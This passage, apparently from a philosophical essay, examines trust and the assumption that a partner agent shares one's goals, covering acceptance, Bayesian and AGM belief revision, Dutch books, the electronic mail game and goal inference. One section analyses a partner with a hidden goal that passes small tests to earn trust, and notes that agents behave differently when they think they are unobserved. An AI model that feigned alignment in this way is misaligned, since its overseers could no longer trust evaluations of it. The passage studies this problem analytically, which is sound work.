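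The absence of a guarantee isn't enough to support that conclusion. A camera operator who thinks her colleagues are 95 per cent likely to do their jobs can turn up for work without suspending any doubt, because those odds are good enough. Möllering (2008) answers in *Inviting or Avoiding Deception through Trust?* that trust concerns situations where people know neither all the possible outcomes nor their probabilities. If the camera operator has no probability to work with, she has to get past her uncertainty in some other way. She may still have a rough estimate, though, and the fewer grounds she has for one, the less reason she has to expect a good result.

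Suspension also goes further than Bratman's acceptance. A person who accepts an assumption acts on it despite her doubts, whereas on Möllering's account a person who trusts no longer expects to be harmed. Her expectations have changed, like those of Kaufmann and colleagues' weak agent when it resets its model of its partner. Möllering thinks that all trusting involves some self-deception.

### The demand for evidence

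The mathematician W. K. Clifford argued in 1877 that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. He imagined a shipowner who suspects that his old ship needs repairs. The owner talks himself out of his doubts, sends the ship to sea full of emigrants, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence he had.

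A person who only accepts the alignment assumption does not break Clifford's rule, since she believes no more than she should. But in his example, a shipowner who kept all his doubts and still "accepted" that the ship was sound would be no better than the one who deceived himself, and perhaps worse. He would still be putting other people at risk on poor evidence, and acceptance permits that only when the stakes justify it. Clifford did allow people to act on probabilities before they had enough evidence for belief, partly because acting and watching the results is how they get more evidence. An agent that relies on its partner in a small matter and watches what happens is doing what he recommended.

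Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, raises a different objection to Holton. She distinguishes two students in the circle. One asks herself whether she trusts the others, concludes that they will catch her, and falls. If she is still afraid, she regards the fear as irrational. The other remains in doubt but falls because the exercise is good for the group. Her fear is reasonable, because it reflects her own assessment of the risk. Hieronymi says that the first student has full-fledged trust and that the second merely *entrusts* herself to the others.

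Hieronymi supports this with an argument about reasons. A student who is convinced by reasons for thinking that the others will catch her comes to believe that they will, but reasons for thinking that trust would be useful can convince her only of its usefulness. The more she has to rely on that usefulness to get herself to fall, the less she trusts the people behind her.

This argument does not show that the doubtful student should stay on her feet. Hieronymi agrees that entrusting something to a person can be fully justified even when confidence in that person is not. Someone who holds the fourth view can therefore make the same decision without calling it "trust". The argument is a bigger problem for Horsburgh and McGeer, because they want the partner to respond to being trusted, and he may be able to tell that he isn't.

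Hieronymi gives the example of a woman and a man who have agreed to meet at a restaurant. She hears that his friends are celebrating somewhere else that evening and doubts that he will come, but she goes anyway. When he arrives and learns this, he may be more hurt by her doubt than impressed by her decision to come. Similarly, a man whose friend tells him a secret despite her doubts may feel distrusted. He may welcome the chance to earn her trust if he thinks her doubts are reasonable, but resent being part of her attempt to build trust if he thinks they are unreasonable.

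Holton and Hieronymi also disagree about trusting what someone says. Suppose a friend accused of a serious mistake says she didn't make it. Holton thinks one can decide to trust her to speak honestly and knowledgeably, and come to believe her as a result. Hieronymi replies that such a belief would be unstable. Anyone who noticed that it came from a decision made for the sake of the friendship would see that nothing connected it to the truth, and a rational person would then stop believing it. In Hieronymi's view, someone who doubts the friend can act as if she were innocent, for instance by giving her another important job, but can't choose to believe it for the sake of the friendship.

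### When trust makes itself true

William James answered Clifford in an 1896 lecture, *The Will to Believe*, partly by arguing that some facts depend on prior faith in them. A few robbers can loot a train full of fairly brave passengers because the robbers can count on one another, while each passenger fears that nobody will back him up if he resists. As long as the passengers all wait for evidence that the others will resist, there won't be any. But if each believed that the whole carriage would rise with him, they would all rise, and nobody would try to rob trains.

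James's passengers are in a kind of Stag Hunt. They already want the same thing and lack only confidence in each other. But if the shopkeeper's employee wants the money in the till, her trust has to change what he wants, or at least give him a reason not to act on it.

James's example may not require belief. A passenger who stands up while privately expecting to be shot looks much the same to the others as one who is certain of their support, and may be just as likely to get them to stand. If a partner responds only to what it sees the agent do, acceptance can have all the benefits James claimed for faith. But if the partner responds to the confidence behind the action, as in Hieronymi's examples, the agent must either have that confidence or fake it. The kind of hope McGeer describes may be a third option, because a person can sincerely hope for something she doesn't expect.

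The size of the effect matters as well. Suppose a fraction *s* of possible partners in Aumann's Stag Hunt will hunt stag whatever the hunter does, and a further fraction *r* will do so only if they see that she trusts them. The rest always hunt hare. If she shows her trust by setting off after the stag, she can expect 9(*s* + *r*). If she hunts hare without showing any trust, she can expect 7 + *s*, as in the ordinary game. Trusting is better for her when

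8*s* + 9*r* > 7

If *s* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.35, she can expect 7.65 from trusting and 7.5 from hunting hare. If *r* is only 0.3, she should hunt hare. If no partners are responsive, the condition becomes *s* > 7/8, the ordinary threshold.

The calculation assumes that she can't look trusting and then hunt hare. If she could, she would average 7.85 in the example where *r* is 0.35, which is better than either honest choice. Her partner therefore has little reason to respond to a friendly manner, just as promises give little assurance in Aumann's argument. But if he can see that she has already committed to the stag, even a selfish partner does better by joining her, since he gets 9 instead of 8.

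In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Albarracin and colleagues used, visible trust gives a selfish partner the opposite incentive, to defect, because he does best by defecting against a player committed to cooperating. Möllering finds both effects in trust generally. The leap gives a dishonest partner more opportunity to deceive. It also places him under a moral obligation, which may hold him back, but only if he recognises such obligations.

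For trust to make itself true, the partner also has to notice it while the partner's choice is still open. The accused friend has either made the mistake or not, and faith in her can't change that. In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulation, the strong agent makes no use of its partner's behaviour, so the weak agent's assumption can't affect where the strong agent goes. The searchers in the fog can observe each other's steps, but A may take the same step towards the well whether it trusts B or is on its way to the hut. In that case, B can't tell from the step that A trusts it.

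Good results can also mislead the person who trusts. If she relies on ten partners and eight cooperate, she can estimate *s* + *r* but not *r* alone, because all eight might have cooperated anyway. To find out whether her trust made a difference, she would have to compare them with similar partners she had not trusted.

### What acceptance commits the agent to

An agent that accepts the alignment assumption has to store its real degree of belief separately and keep updating it. In the earlier example of the well, A should plan as if B were certain to pursue the shared goal, but use its real estimate of 0.7 as the prior when it learns from B's steps, because with a prior of 1 it could never discover that B had a different goal.

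Being honest about whether a partner shares one's goals also means not lowering one's confidence for convenience. Hieronymi observes that people who have decided to take a risk on someone often tell themselves that he will probably let them down, so that it will hurt less if he does. She suggests that this usually fails because wanting to avoid hurt is not a reason to doubt him, just as the usefulness of trust is not a reason to believe in him.

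A can use the same threshold that justified relying on B to decide when to stop. If A has as much to gain as to lose, it should stop when the probability falls below 1/2, which in this example happens after a single wrong step. A may have reason to be more patient if it hopes that B will respond to being trusted, and could decide to continue for three more steps whatever B does. But it should fix that number before it starts, because otherwise it can excuse each wrong step by assuming that B needs more time to respond. Even Möllering, who thinks trust always requires a leap, denies that this makes trust irreversible or unconditional. The members of the temporary teams he describes are more cautious at first than they appear.

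A must also use the assumption only for the task for which A accepted it. The shopkeeper who leaves her employee with the till has not decided to give him the keys to the safe. This limit is harder to keep for the weak agent on the ring. Walking towards its partner as if the partner were at the shared target may be its best move. But it should not also conclude that it knows its own position, because the only support for that conclusion is an assumption it adopted to decide where to walk.

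## Whether the change of expectations is rational

When an agent resets its expectations, it stops treating its partner's goal as an open question. Whether this is rational depends on the kind of change. The agent may have learned something about its partner, it may only be supposing something in order to make a plan, or it may have changed its opinion without learning anything. Philosophers have proposed norms for each.

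### Learning from a signal

Suppose the searchers in the fog can now ring bells, and B rings to signal that it will head for the well. Until then, A gave this a probability of 0.5. B would ring with probability 0.9 if it was going to the well and 0.3 if it was going to the bridge. By Bayes' rule, A's new probability is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

The reset would raise A's confidence to 1, but the bell justifies only half of that increase. A second, equally informative ring would raise A's confidence to 0.9, and a third to 0.96. More rings would never raise it to 1 as long as a partner heading for the bridge might also ring.

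The difference can change what A should do. In Aumann's Stag Hunt, a hunter who is 0.75 sure that her partner will hunt stag should hunt hare, because the threshold for hunting stag is 7/8. If she had reset her expectations, she would hunt stag.

The reset gives A the beliefs it should have if it had learned for certain that B was heading for the well, although A has learned only that B rang a bell.

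### Supposing something for the sake of a plan

An agent can also ask what would follow if its partner shared its goal, without believing that it does. Frank Ramsey suggested that a person believes "if *p*, then *q*" when she would believe *q* after adding *p* to her beliefs. The weak agent on the ring, five cells clockwise of a partner that has stopped, can suppose that the partner is at the shared target, cell 30. It then believes "if my partner is at 30, I am at 35", and can use this to plan its next step. This is harmless as long as the agent doesn't come to believe unconditionally that it is at 35.

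In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulation the "if" does get dropped, because of the equation numbered 4 in the preprint and 5 in the journal version. This equation determines how the agent revises its belief about its own position. With 60 cells, the agent multiplies three things together for each cell and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

(old belief) × (evidence from the sensor) × (α × *m* + (1 − α) / 60)

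Here *m* is the probability, according to the agent's partner model, that the agent would be in that cell. The reset changes the partner model, which changes *m* and therefore the agent's belief about where it is.

Suppose the weak agent's partner model puts the partner at cell 30 with probability 0.75 and at cell 15 with probability 0.25. The agent itself would then be at 35 or 20. The reset replaces these two probabilities with 1 and 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that neither agent moves, that the sensor tells the weak agent nothing, that it starts with no idea where it is, and that its partner model stays the same. With α at 0.2, its beliefs about its own position are:

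| | Cell 35 | Cell 20 | All other cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Using 0.75, after one step** | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| **Using 1, after one step** | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| **Using 0.75, after three steps** | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| **Using 1, after three steps** | 0.99 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

After three steps, the agent that used 0.75 favours cell 35 over cell 20 by about 17 to 1, and the agent that used 1 favours it by 4,096 to 1. If each then finds evidence that favours cell 20 by 100 to 1, the first will favour cell 20 by about 6 to 1, but the second will still favour cell 35 by about 41 to 1.

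Even the first agent is more confident than it should be. If it thinks its partner is at cell 30 with probability 0.75, it should think that it is itself at cell 35 with probability 0.75, however long they both stand still. It reaches 0.92 because it counts the same belief about its partner again at every step. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that an agent can settle on "spurious fixed points" when its beliefs about itself and its partner feed into each other, and they use α to limit the effect.

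A different design could use the supposition only for planning. The agent would need two partner models, one with the reset for choosing its steps and one without it for estimating its position. Kaufmann and colleagues' agents use the same free energy to choose actions and to revise beliefs, so they also come to believe whatever they assume for planning.

### Planning to replace one's opinion

A might replace a probability of 0.5 with 1 without learning or supposing anything. The usual objection to this is a betting argument. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent regards as fair one by one but that are certain to lose it money overall. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) describes David Lewis's version of the argument, which uses bets at different times to argue that an agent should *plan* to respond to new evidence by conditioning on it, which means using Bayes' rule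 as in the example of the bell.

Two bets are enough to guarantee that A loses money if A plans to reset at noon whatever happens. In the morning, A thinks there is a 0.5 probability that B will go to the well. A bookie offers A 50 cents for a ticket that A must redeem for a dollar if B goes there. A thinks this is a fair price and sells. At noon, A becomes certain that B will go to the well, so it buys the ticket back for a dollar, which it now considers a fair price. A has then lost 50 cents, whether or not B goes to the well.

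If A plans to reset only when the bell rings, the bookie needs one more bet. In the morning, A sells the ticket for 75 cents, but the sale is cancelled if B doesn't ring. If B rings, A buys the ticket back for a dollar and loses 25 cents. Otherwise A loses nothing. To make the loss certain, the bookie also sells A a ticket in the morning that pays 25 cents if B rings. A thinks B will ring with probability 0.6, so it considers 15 cents a fair price. A now loses 15 cents whether B rings or not. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott, 2008) gives a similar example in which three wagers cost the agent two cents whatever happens.

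As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, Bas van Fraassen pointed out that this argument works only if the bookie knows in the morning how A will change its mind. If A's leap of faith is unplanned, the bookie doesn't know whether to buy or sell, and he will lose money if he buys at 50 cents and A becomes more suspicious instead. The argument therefore counts only against planning to reset.

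It also doesn't apply to Kaufmann and colleagues' simulation as they ran it. Their agents are aligned from the first step, so they never hold the earlier opinion that a bookie would need to exploit. It would apply to an agent programmed to estimate the probability that its partner shares its goal and then round this up to 1.

An unplanned change of expectations can be reasonable. A may realise that it has overlooked a possibility, such as that B belongs to a search party with orders to meet at the well. Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that A never considered, so A has to rebuild its model and decide how probable the new hypothesis is. But A's reason for changing its expectations would then concern B. The fact that the search would be easier if B shared A's goal is not a reason of that kind.

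Philosophers also disagree about how much the argument proves against plans. According to the encyclopedia, it can be rational to leave oneself open to such a loss. If the reset got A to the well, A might think that was worth losing 50 cents. The bets would still reveal a tension in A's opinions, because A now thinks one probability is right but plans to adopt another without a reason.

Some philosophers have used similar bets to defend a principle called *Reflection*, which says that if you suppose you will later give something probability x, your probability for it now, on that supposition, should be x. David Christensen's counterexample is a man who has taken a drug that will convince him in an hour that he can fly. He should not conclude that he will be able to fly. A is in a similar position if it plans to reset at noon. It knows that it will be certain of B by then, but also that its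 certainty will have nothing to do with B, so in the morning it should stay at 0.5.

Counterexamples like this raise doubts about all arguments from bets over time. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* considers whether to reject them all, including Lewis's, and criticises Rachael Briggs's proposed test for telling the good ones from the bad. J. Dmitri Gallow (2019) argues that such arguments for conditioning are invalid. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) agrees that the betting argument for Reflection fails, but argues that, under suitable conditions, it is irrational to actually carry out a change of opinion that violates Reflection.

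Maher's position seems the best basis for criticising a planned leap of faith. The man who has already taken the drug can't control what he will soon believe, but he can allow for it in advance. A has not yet reset its expectations, so if it goes ahead, it is more like someone who takes the drug in order to become convinced that he can fly.

### Revising beliefs without probabilities

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of belief change that doesn't use probabilities. In this theory, called *AGM* after their initials, an agent's beliefs are a set of sentences, *K*, which includes everything that follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the standard way to revise *K* by a new sentence *p*:

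*K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

The agent first removes enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply that *p* is false. It then adds *p* and everything that now follows. If the weak agent has no opinion on whether its partner is at cell 30, it has nothing to remove. But it knows that it is five cells clockwise of its partner, so when it adds "my partner is at 30", it must also add "I am at 35".

AGM describes the reset well. The agent goes from having no opinion to full belief, with no intermediate degree such as 0.75, and it adopts all the consequences as well. One of the theory's basic postulates, *Success*, requires that *p* always belongs to *K* ∗ *p*, so an agent that revises its beliefs by "my partner shares my goal" will always end up believing it. This does not justify the reset, because Success applies only once the agent is revising by *p*. The theory assumes that *p* should be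 accepted and specifies how to adjust the agent's other beliefs to fit.

According to the encyclopedia, Success is the most controversial of the six basic postulates for revision, because an agent may reasonably find some claims too implausible to believe. In some later theories, the agent first decides whether to accept *p* and revises its beliefs only if it does. In *credibility-limited revision*, for example, it accepts only sentences it considers credible. In *selective revision*, it may accept only part of what it hears. If B says "I'm going to the well and I'll wait for you there", A might believe the first half but not the second.

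Under these theories, A still has to decide whether "B is heading for the well" is credible enough to accept. The theories are also designed for agents that receive information from outside, whereas in a leap of faith A supplies the new sentence itself.

Undoing the leap can be difficult too. Suppose the weak agent later has to give up "my partner is at 30". It must then also give up either "I am at 35" or "I am five cells clockwise of my partner", because together they imply that its partner is at 30. In AGM, a ranking of how firmly the agent holds each belief determines this choice. The weak agent should keep its belief about the distance, which it can observe, and give up its belief about its own position. If it has forgotten how it arrived at that position, it may give up the distance instead.

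Belief revision theorists also distinguish between learning something about an unchanged world and learning that the world has changed. The encyclopedia's example is a table with either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If someone hears that there is a book on the table, they can conclude that there is no magazine. But if they hear that a visitor has just put a book there, they can't rule out the magazine, because it may have been there already.

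Goal alignment in the simulation is meant to be a change in the partner as well as in the agent's opinion of it. If B really has just given up the bridge, A should expect B to head for the well from now on. But A should not reinterpret B's earlier steps. B may have taken them on its way to the bridge, so they are not a reliable guide to where the well is.

### When each agent waits for the other

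So far, B's choice has been a fact for A to find out, but B's choice may also depend on what it expects A to do. Suppose each agent will give up its private goal only if it is confident enough that the other will too. Then, as with High and Low in Hi-Lo, the agents make whichever choice they both expect. Aligning and not aligning are therefore both stable, and the evidence about what each agent wants may fit either outcome equally well.

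This makes the reset look more reasonable, because if both agents become certain at the same moment and act on that certainty, each makes the other's belief true. Kaufmann and colleagues' agents always become certain together, since they share the same γ.

One agent can't arrange this alone. If A leaps while B stays cautious, A expects B to give up the bridge, but B keeps going there. A needs reason to think that B is leaping too, and B needs reason to think the same of A. Each may also need reason to think that the other has such reason. Common knowledge would make both leaps reasonable, and one might hope that a good approximation to it would too.

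### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that it may not. In the game, two players have to coordinate, but only one learns which of two situations they are in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* calls the players Lizzi and Joanna and gives the two situations probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. The version below makes them hunters and simplifies Rubinstein's payoffs, but the reasoning is the same.

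There is a stag in the valley on 49 per cent of days, and only Lizzi can see whether it is there. If both hunters go out on a day with a stag, each gains 2. A hunter who goes out alone, or when there is no stag, loses 4. A hunter who stays at home neither gains nor loses. When there is a stag, Lizzi's computer automatically e-mails Joanna's. Joanna's computer sends back a confirmation, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1 in 100 chance of being lost. Each hunter then sees how many messages her own computer has sent and decides whether to go out.

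Going out on a day with a stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter will go with a probability above 2/3. The hunters can reason as follows:

- If Lizzi's computer has sent no messages, there is no stag, so she stays at home.
- If Joanna's has sent none, either there is no stag or the first message got lost. She is about 99 per cent sure that there is no stag, so she stays at home.
- If Lizzi's has sent one, she knows there is a stag but has had no reply. Either her message got lost or Joanna's confirmation did. The probability that it was her own message is 1/1.99, or just over one half, and in that case Joanna will stay at home. The chance that Joanna will go is therefore below 2/3, and Lizzi stays at home.
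- If Joanna's has sent one, she has had no reply to her confirmation. It is slightly more likely than not that the confirmation got lost, in which case Lizzi has sent only one message and will stay at home. So Joanna stays at home too.

The same argument applies to two or more messages. After 20 messages, both hunters know that there is a stag, both know that they both know it, and so on for many levels. They still stay at home, as if Joanna had never heard about the stag. If they had stood together and watched it walk into the valley, they could both have gone out, each expecting the other to come.

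Two agents that try to agree by message to give up their private goals can get stuck in the same way. Before committing, each wants to know that the other received its last message, but any confirmation is another message whose receipt must be confirmed.

### How to escape the result

More realistic conditions don't necessarily change the result. *Faulty Communication* reports that it still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when there are more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. It may also hold if the players can choose whether to communicate.

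The result depends on the stakes. If a hunter who went out alone lost only 1 instead of 4, Lizzi would be willing to go without a reply, because a chance of just under one half of gaining 2 would outweigh a chance of just over one half of losing 1. The hunters could then coordinate as soon as the first message arrived. With these probabilities, the messages prevent coordination only when a hunter's loss from going alone would be about as large as her gain from going together, or larger. In Aumann's Stag Hunt, she risks losing 7 to gain 1.

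Sending fewer messages also helps. Suppose Lizzi's computer sends a single message and nobody expects a reply. Lizzi is then 99 per cent sure that Joanna has received it, so if Joanna will go out when she receives it, Lizzi can expect to gain 1.94 by going out. Joanna will go, because she learns from the message that there is a stag and that Lizzi is on her way. Confirmations were meant to reassure the hunters, but they made each hunter worry when no reply came.

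*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator, so that both players receive the same kind of information. Suppose the mediator sees the stag and sends each hunter one message, and each message independently has a 1 in 100 chance of getting lost. A hunter who gets a message is 99 per cent sure that the other got one too. With the payoffs above, both can go out whenever they get a message, as long as the chance of loss is below one third. If messages can get lost at all, neither hunter ever knows that the other knows about the stag.

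The hunters, then, need enough confidence at every level. A comment on the LessWrong post *contra common knowledge* suggests replacing strict common knowledge with a probabilistic version, "p-common knowledge". One way to define this is that everyone is at least 99 per cent sure of something, at least 99 per cent sure that everyone else is at least 99 per cent sure of it, and so on. The mediator's messages can give the hunters this confidence, but the chain of confirmations can't, because whoever is waiting for a reply is always less than half sure that her last message arrived.

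Real hunters might not reason this far. After a few confirmations, most people would probably consider the matter settled and go. This works if both stop worrying at about the same point, but a hunter who follows the argument to the end, or expects her partner to, will still stay at home.

### What each view can still claim

If "we align" and "we do not" are both stable, a modeller can now defend assuming alignment as a choice to study agents that have already reached "we align", which is a better defence than convenience. Setting the same γ for both agents builds in this assumption. But the electronic mail game shows that even a long exchange of messages might not have brought the agents to "we align".

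An agent that treats the shared goal as a hypothesis doesn't need the reset. It stays at 0.75 after hearing the bell, and a bookie can't exploit it. But Lizzi and Joanna also follow Bayes' rule at every step, and they never catch a stag. When each agent's choice depends on what it expects of the other, conditioning on the evidence can leave both in the worse of the two stable states.

Team reasoning can lead the hunters to go hunting. Suppose they adopt the plan that Lizzi goes whenever there is a stag and Joanna goes whenever she has received a message. On days with a stag, this plan gives them an average of 1.96 each. Lizzi still has a reason to follow it if she gets no reply. If she goes, she is about as likely to meet Joanna as to be alone, so the pair's expected total is close to zero. If she stays at home, there is almost an even chance that Joanna is hunting alone, and the expected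 total is about −2. When Lizzi reasoned as an individual, she ignored the harm her absence would do to Joanna. However, the plan depends on both of them reasoning as a team, and Sugden's version of team reasoning requires assurance of that. Confirming each other's e-mails can't give them this assurance, for the same reason that it couldn't give them common knowledge of the stag.

The betting argument is about changes of belief, so it doesn't apply to an agent that only *accepts* the alignment assumption. Such an agent can plan as if B were certain to go to the well and still price the bookie's ticket at 75 cents. But acceptance can't get Lizzi to go out once she has noticed that no reply has come, because the odds are then too poor for the stakes. The hunters could, however, agree beforehand to treat the first message as settling the matter and not to check for replies. Lizzi would then set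 out while still 99 per cent sure that Joanna had heard.

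## What a partner's behaviour can show about its goals

Lizzi and Joanna never doubted that they both wanted the stag. An agent that is unsure of its partner's goal can watch what the partner does and apply Bayes' rule, but what it learns depends on how it explains the partner's behaviour.

### One wrong step

Suppose again that A can see where B is, and that the well lies clockwise from B and the bridge anticlockwise. B steps anticlockwise. It may be heading for the bridge, or it may want to reach the well but believe that the well lies anticlockwise. It may also have planned badly, for instance by setting out without a rope and having to go back for one, or its foot may have slipped.

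Each explanation predicts something different about what B will do next. If B made a slip, it should turn round at once. If it went to fetch the rope, it should turn round once it has the rope. If it has a false belief about where the well is, it should keep going until it reaches the place where it expects the well and finds nothing. If it wants to reach the bridge, it should stop there.

To see how the explanations compete, leave out bad planning and suppose that B steps the way it means to 90 per cent of the time. A gives the well a probability of 0.7. It also thinks that if B wants the well, there is a 0.1 chance that B is wrong about the direction. Bayes' rule then gives:

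| | Before | After one wrong step | After three wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B wants the well and knows where it is** | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| **B wants the well but has the direction wrong** | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| **B wants the bridge** | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Three steps are enough to rule out slips. But further steps in the same direction won't help A decide between a false belief and a different goal, because B would take them in either case. The explanation involving the bridge remains about four times as likely as the other, as it was at the start, until A sees something else, such as B walking past the bridge without stopping.

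Bad planning is harder to model. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, built a model that infers an agent's goal on the assumption that the agent plans only a few steps ahead, occasionally does something unintended, and sometimes confuses its goal with a similar one. They compared the model's inferences with people's.

In the first experiment, an agent in a maze had one of three gems as its goal. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one sequence, the agent used a key on the first door on the way to the red gem without collecting the other keys it needed, and got stuck at the second door. People recognised that its goal was the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they could see it would never get there. The observer also inferred that the goal was the red gem. A standard inverse-planning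 observer, which assumes that agents plan through the whole maze and make only random errors in single moves, shifted towards the yellow gem, because that was the only one the agent could still reach.

In the second experiment, the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it spelled "paer", people concluded that it meant "pear". The standard observer preferred "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". Across all the sequences, the new observer's probabilities correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, better than any of the simpler models. (Some simpler models did slightly better when the only mistakes were slips.)

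A partner that fails to reach a shared goal may therefore still have been pursuing it, and people seem to allow for this. But Alanqary and colleagues gave both the people and the observer a short list of possible goals, and no agent was trying to hide its goal. Each kind of mistake an observer allows for gives it another way to explain away evidence that a goal is not shared. If A blames bad planning for every step B takes away from the well, nothing B does can count against the alignment assumption.

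### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how far such explanations can go. They describe a person by a *reward function* R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns what she wants into actions and includes all her biases. Together these produce her *policy* π, a complete account of what she would do in every situation:

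p(R) = π

An observer can at best learn a partner's policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. One such planner always produces π, whatever R is. So even knowing everything a person would ever do would not rule out any account of what she wants.

If B always walks to the well, for example, all of these explanations fit:

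- B wants to reach the well and plans competently.
- B wants to avoid the well and always chooses the worst action for that purpose.
- B wants nothing and just walks that way.
- B has no interest in the well, but at each point wants to take exactly the step that it takes.

Occam's razor may not favour the first explanation, even though it looks simpler than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. The program for "B wants nothing" needs little more than a description of what B does. The program for "B wants to avoid the well" is about as long as the one for the first explanation, since it only reverses the sign of both the reward and the planner. A realistic account of a person, including her actual wants and biases, is longer than the strangest of its rivals. Armstrong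 and Mindermann call these results semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that favours the right answer.

They conclude that an observer can infer what a person wants only by assuming something about her rationality or her wants that no observation of her behaviour can establish. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share assumptions of this kind.

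The searchers in the fog also rely on such an assumption. In the first example of Bayes' rule, A assumed that B steps in the right direction 80 per cent of the time, so one clockwise step raised the probability of the well from 0.5 to 0.8. If A had assumed that B steps in the wrong direction 80 per cent of the time, the same step would have lowered the probability to 0.2.

A might try to measure B's competence, instead of assuming it, by watching B do a task where B's goal isn't in doubt. This is often sensible, but it replaces an assumption about B's competence with one about what B wants in that task.

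A may also not need to know which explanation is correct if it only wants to predict where B will go, because B will go to the well whether it likes the well and chooses wisely or hates the well and always chooses badly. The difference matters if A wants to help, because A would have to decide whether to carry B to the well or keep B away from it.

### When both goals call for the same action

Even if A is right about B's competence, it can learn about B's goal only from actions that depend on that goal. This is easiest to see when Bayes' rule is written with odds:

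odds of the shared goal after *x* = odds before *x* × P(*x* | shared goal) / P(*x* | private goal)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. If the well and the bridge both lie clockwise from B, the ratio for a clockwise step is 1, so even a thousand such steps would not change the odds. Similarly, a colleague's years of reliable work may show very little about her private goals if she has never had a chance to pursue them at work.

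A partner with a private goal can also keep the ratio at 1 on purpose. Suppose B will gain 20 points if A comes to trust it with something valuable. A sets B ten small tests, and if B has a private goal, it loses 1 point by passing each one. It would still end up 10 points ahead by passing them all, so A learns nothing from seeing B pass. If A's trust were worth only 8 points, B would lose 2 points by pretending, and passing all ten tests would be good evidence that it shared the goal. The tests are informative only if a partner with a private goal would lose more by passing them than it would gain from being trusted. Good behaviour when little is at stake is therefore poor evidence of how a partner will behave when much more is.

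Pretending is also hard to do perfectly. If a B with a private goal matches an aligned partner's behaviour in 95 per cent of steps, each step that looks aligned has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. One such step is very weak evidence, but 50 in a row favour the shared goal by 13 to 1. A can learn more if it watches B when B thinks it is alone, or if B can't tell a test from the real occasion.

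### Whether a promise is evidence

If A asked B what it was going to do, the answer would have a likelihood ratio of 1, according to Aumann's 1990 argument about promises in the Stag Hunt. Even a player who plans to hunt hare gains a point if her partner hunts stag, so she would promise to hunt stag whatever she planned.

One reply is that the promise may change what she intends. If her partner believes her and hunts the stag, she gets 9 by keeping her word and only 8 by breaking it. Economists call a promise like this *self-committing*. It isn't *self-signalling*, because she would want her partner to believe it even if she didn't mean it. Aumann's argument is strongest when a hunter has decided on hare before she speaks. If the hunters talk first and decide afterwards, each may choose the stag because she expects the other to believe her. But she has to be more than 7/8 sure of that, so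 the promise helps only partners who already think promises work.

The argument also depends on a one-point difference in payoff. Suppose that stag hunters frighten the hares, so that someone who hunts hare alone gets 6 instead of 8. A hunter who means to hunt hare now hopes her partner will too, since she would then get 7 rather than 6. She has no reason to promise to hunt stag, so a partner who hears that promise can take it as evidence that the speaker means to hunt stag.

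Finally, many people dislike breaking their word or worry about their reputation. In Aumann's game, a false promise gains a hare hunter only 1 point, so even a mild dislike of lying could stop her from making it. But not every hunter has such scruples. Suppose that before a hunter speaks, her partner puts the chance that she will hunt stag at 0.7, and that everyone who means to hunt stag is willing to promise it. Her promise will then raise that chance above 7/8 only if more than two thirds of those who mean to hunt hare would refuse to make it.

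### Finding actions that distinguish the goals

Since so much behaviour fits either goal, A should look for situations where the two goals call for different actions. On Kaufmann and colleagues' ring of 60 cells, the strong agent's shared target is at cell 30 and its private one at cell 15. From cell 20, the shortest routes to the two targets go in opposite directions, so a single step is informative. From cell 40, both routes go anticlockwise, and an observer learns nothing from the next ten steps. The routes go in opposite directions from 28 of the 60 cells and in the same direction from another 28. The remaining four are the two targets and the cells directly opposite them. But the weak agent doesn't know which cell its partner is in, so it can't tell an informative step from an uninformative one.

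A partner that wants its goal to be understood can choose actions that reveal it. *Interactive inference* shows this in simulations of two agents in a maze with a red button and a blue one. The agents infer a joint goal from each other's movements, and to succeed they must both press the same button. In one simulation, only the "leader" knows which button is correct. It can reach either button in three moves through a central corridor, but the first two moves are the same for both buttons, so the follower learns nothing until the third. The leader can instead take five moves around the edge of the maze. This route makes sense for only one of the buttons, so it gives the follower an early clue.

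Over 100 repetitions, leaders strongly preferred the longer route in roughly the first five trials. From about the tenth trial, when followers had become more certain, leaders were more likely to take the short one. Leaders received no special reward for signalling. The leader represents the goal as shared and prefers actions that reduce uncertainty about it, in this case the follower's. When the researchers removed this preference, leaders took the longer route less often and the pairs' success rate rose more slowly.

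The leader's detour is good evidence about which button it is heading for. It is weaker evidence that the leader means well, because a partner who wanted to mislead A could also take two extra steps if it expected to gain enough. That problem doesn't arise in the simulation, where no agent benefits from misleading the other.

### Checking the partner model

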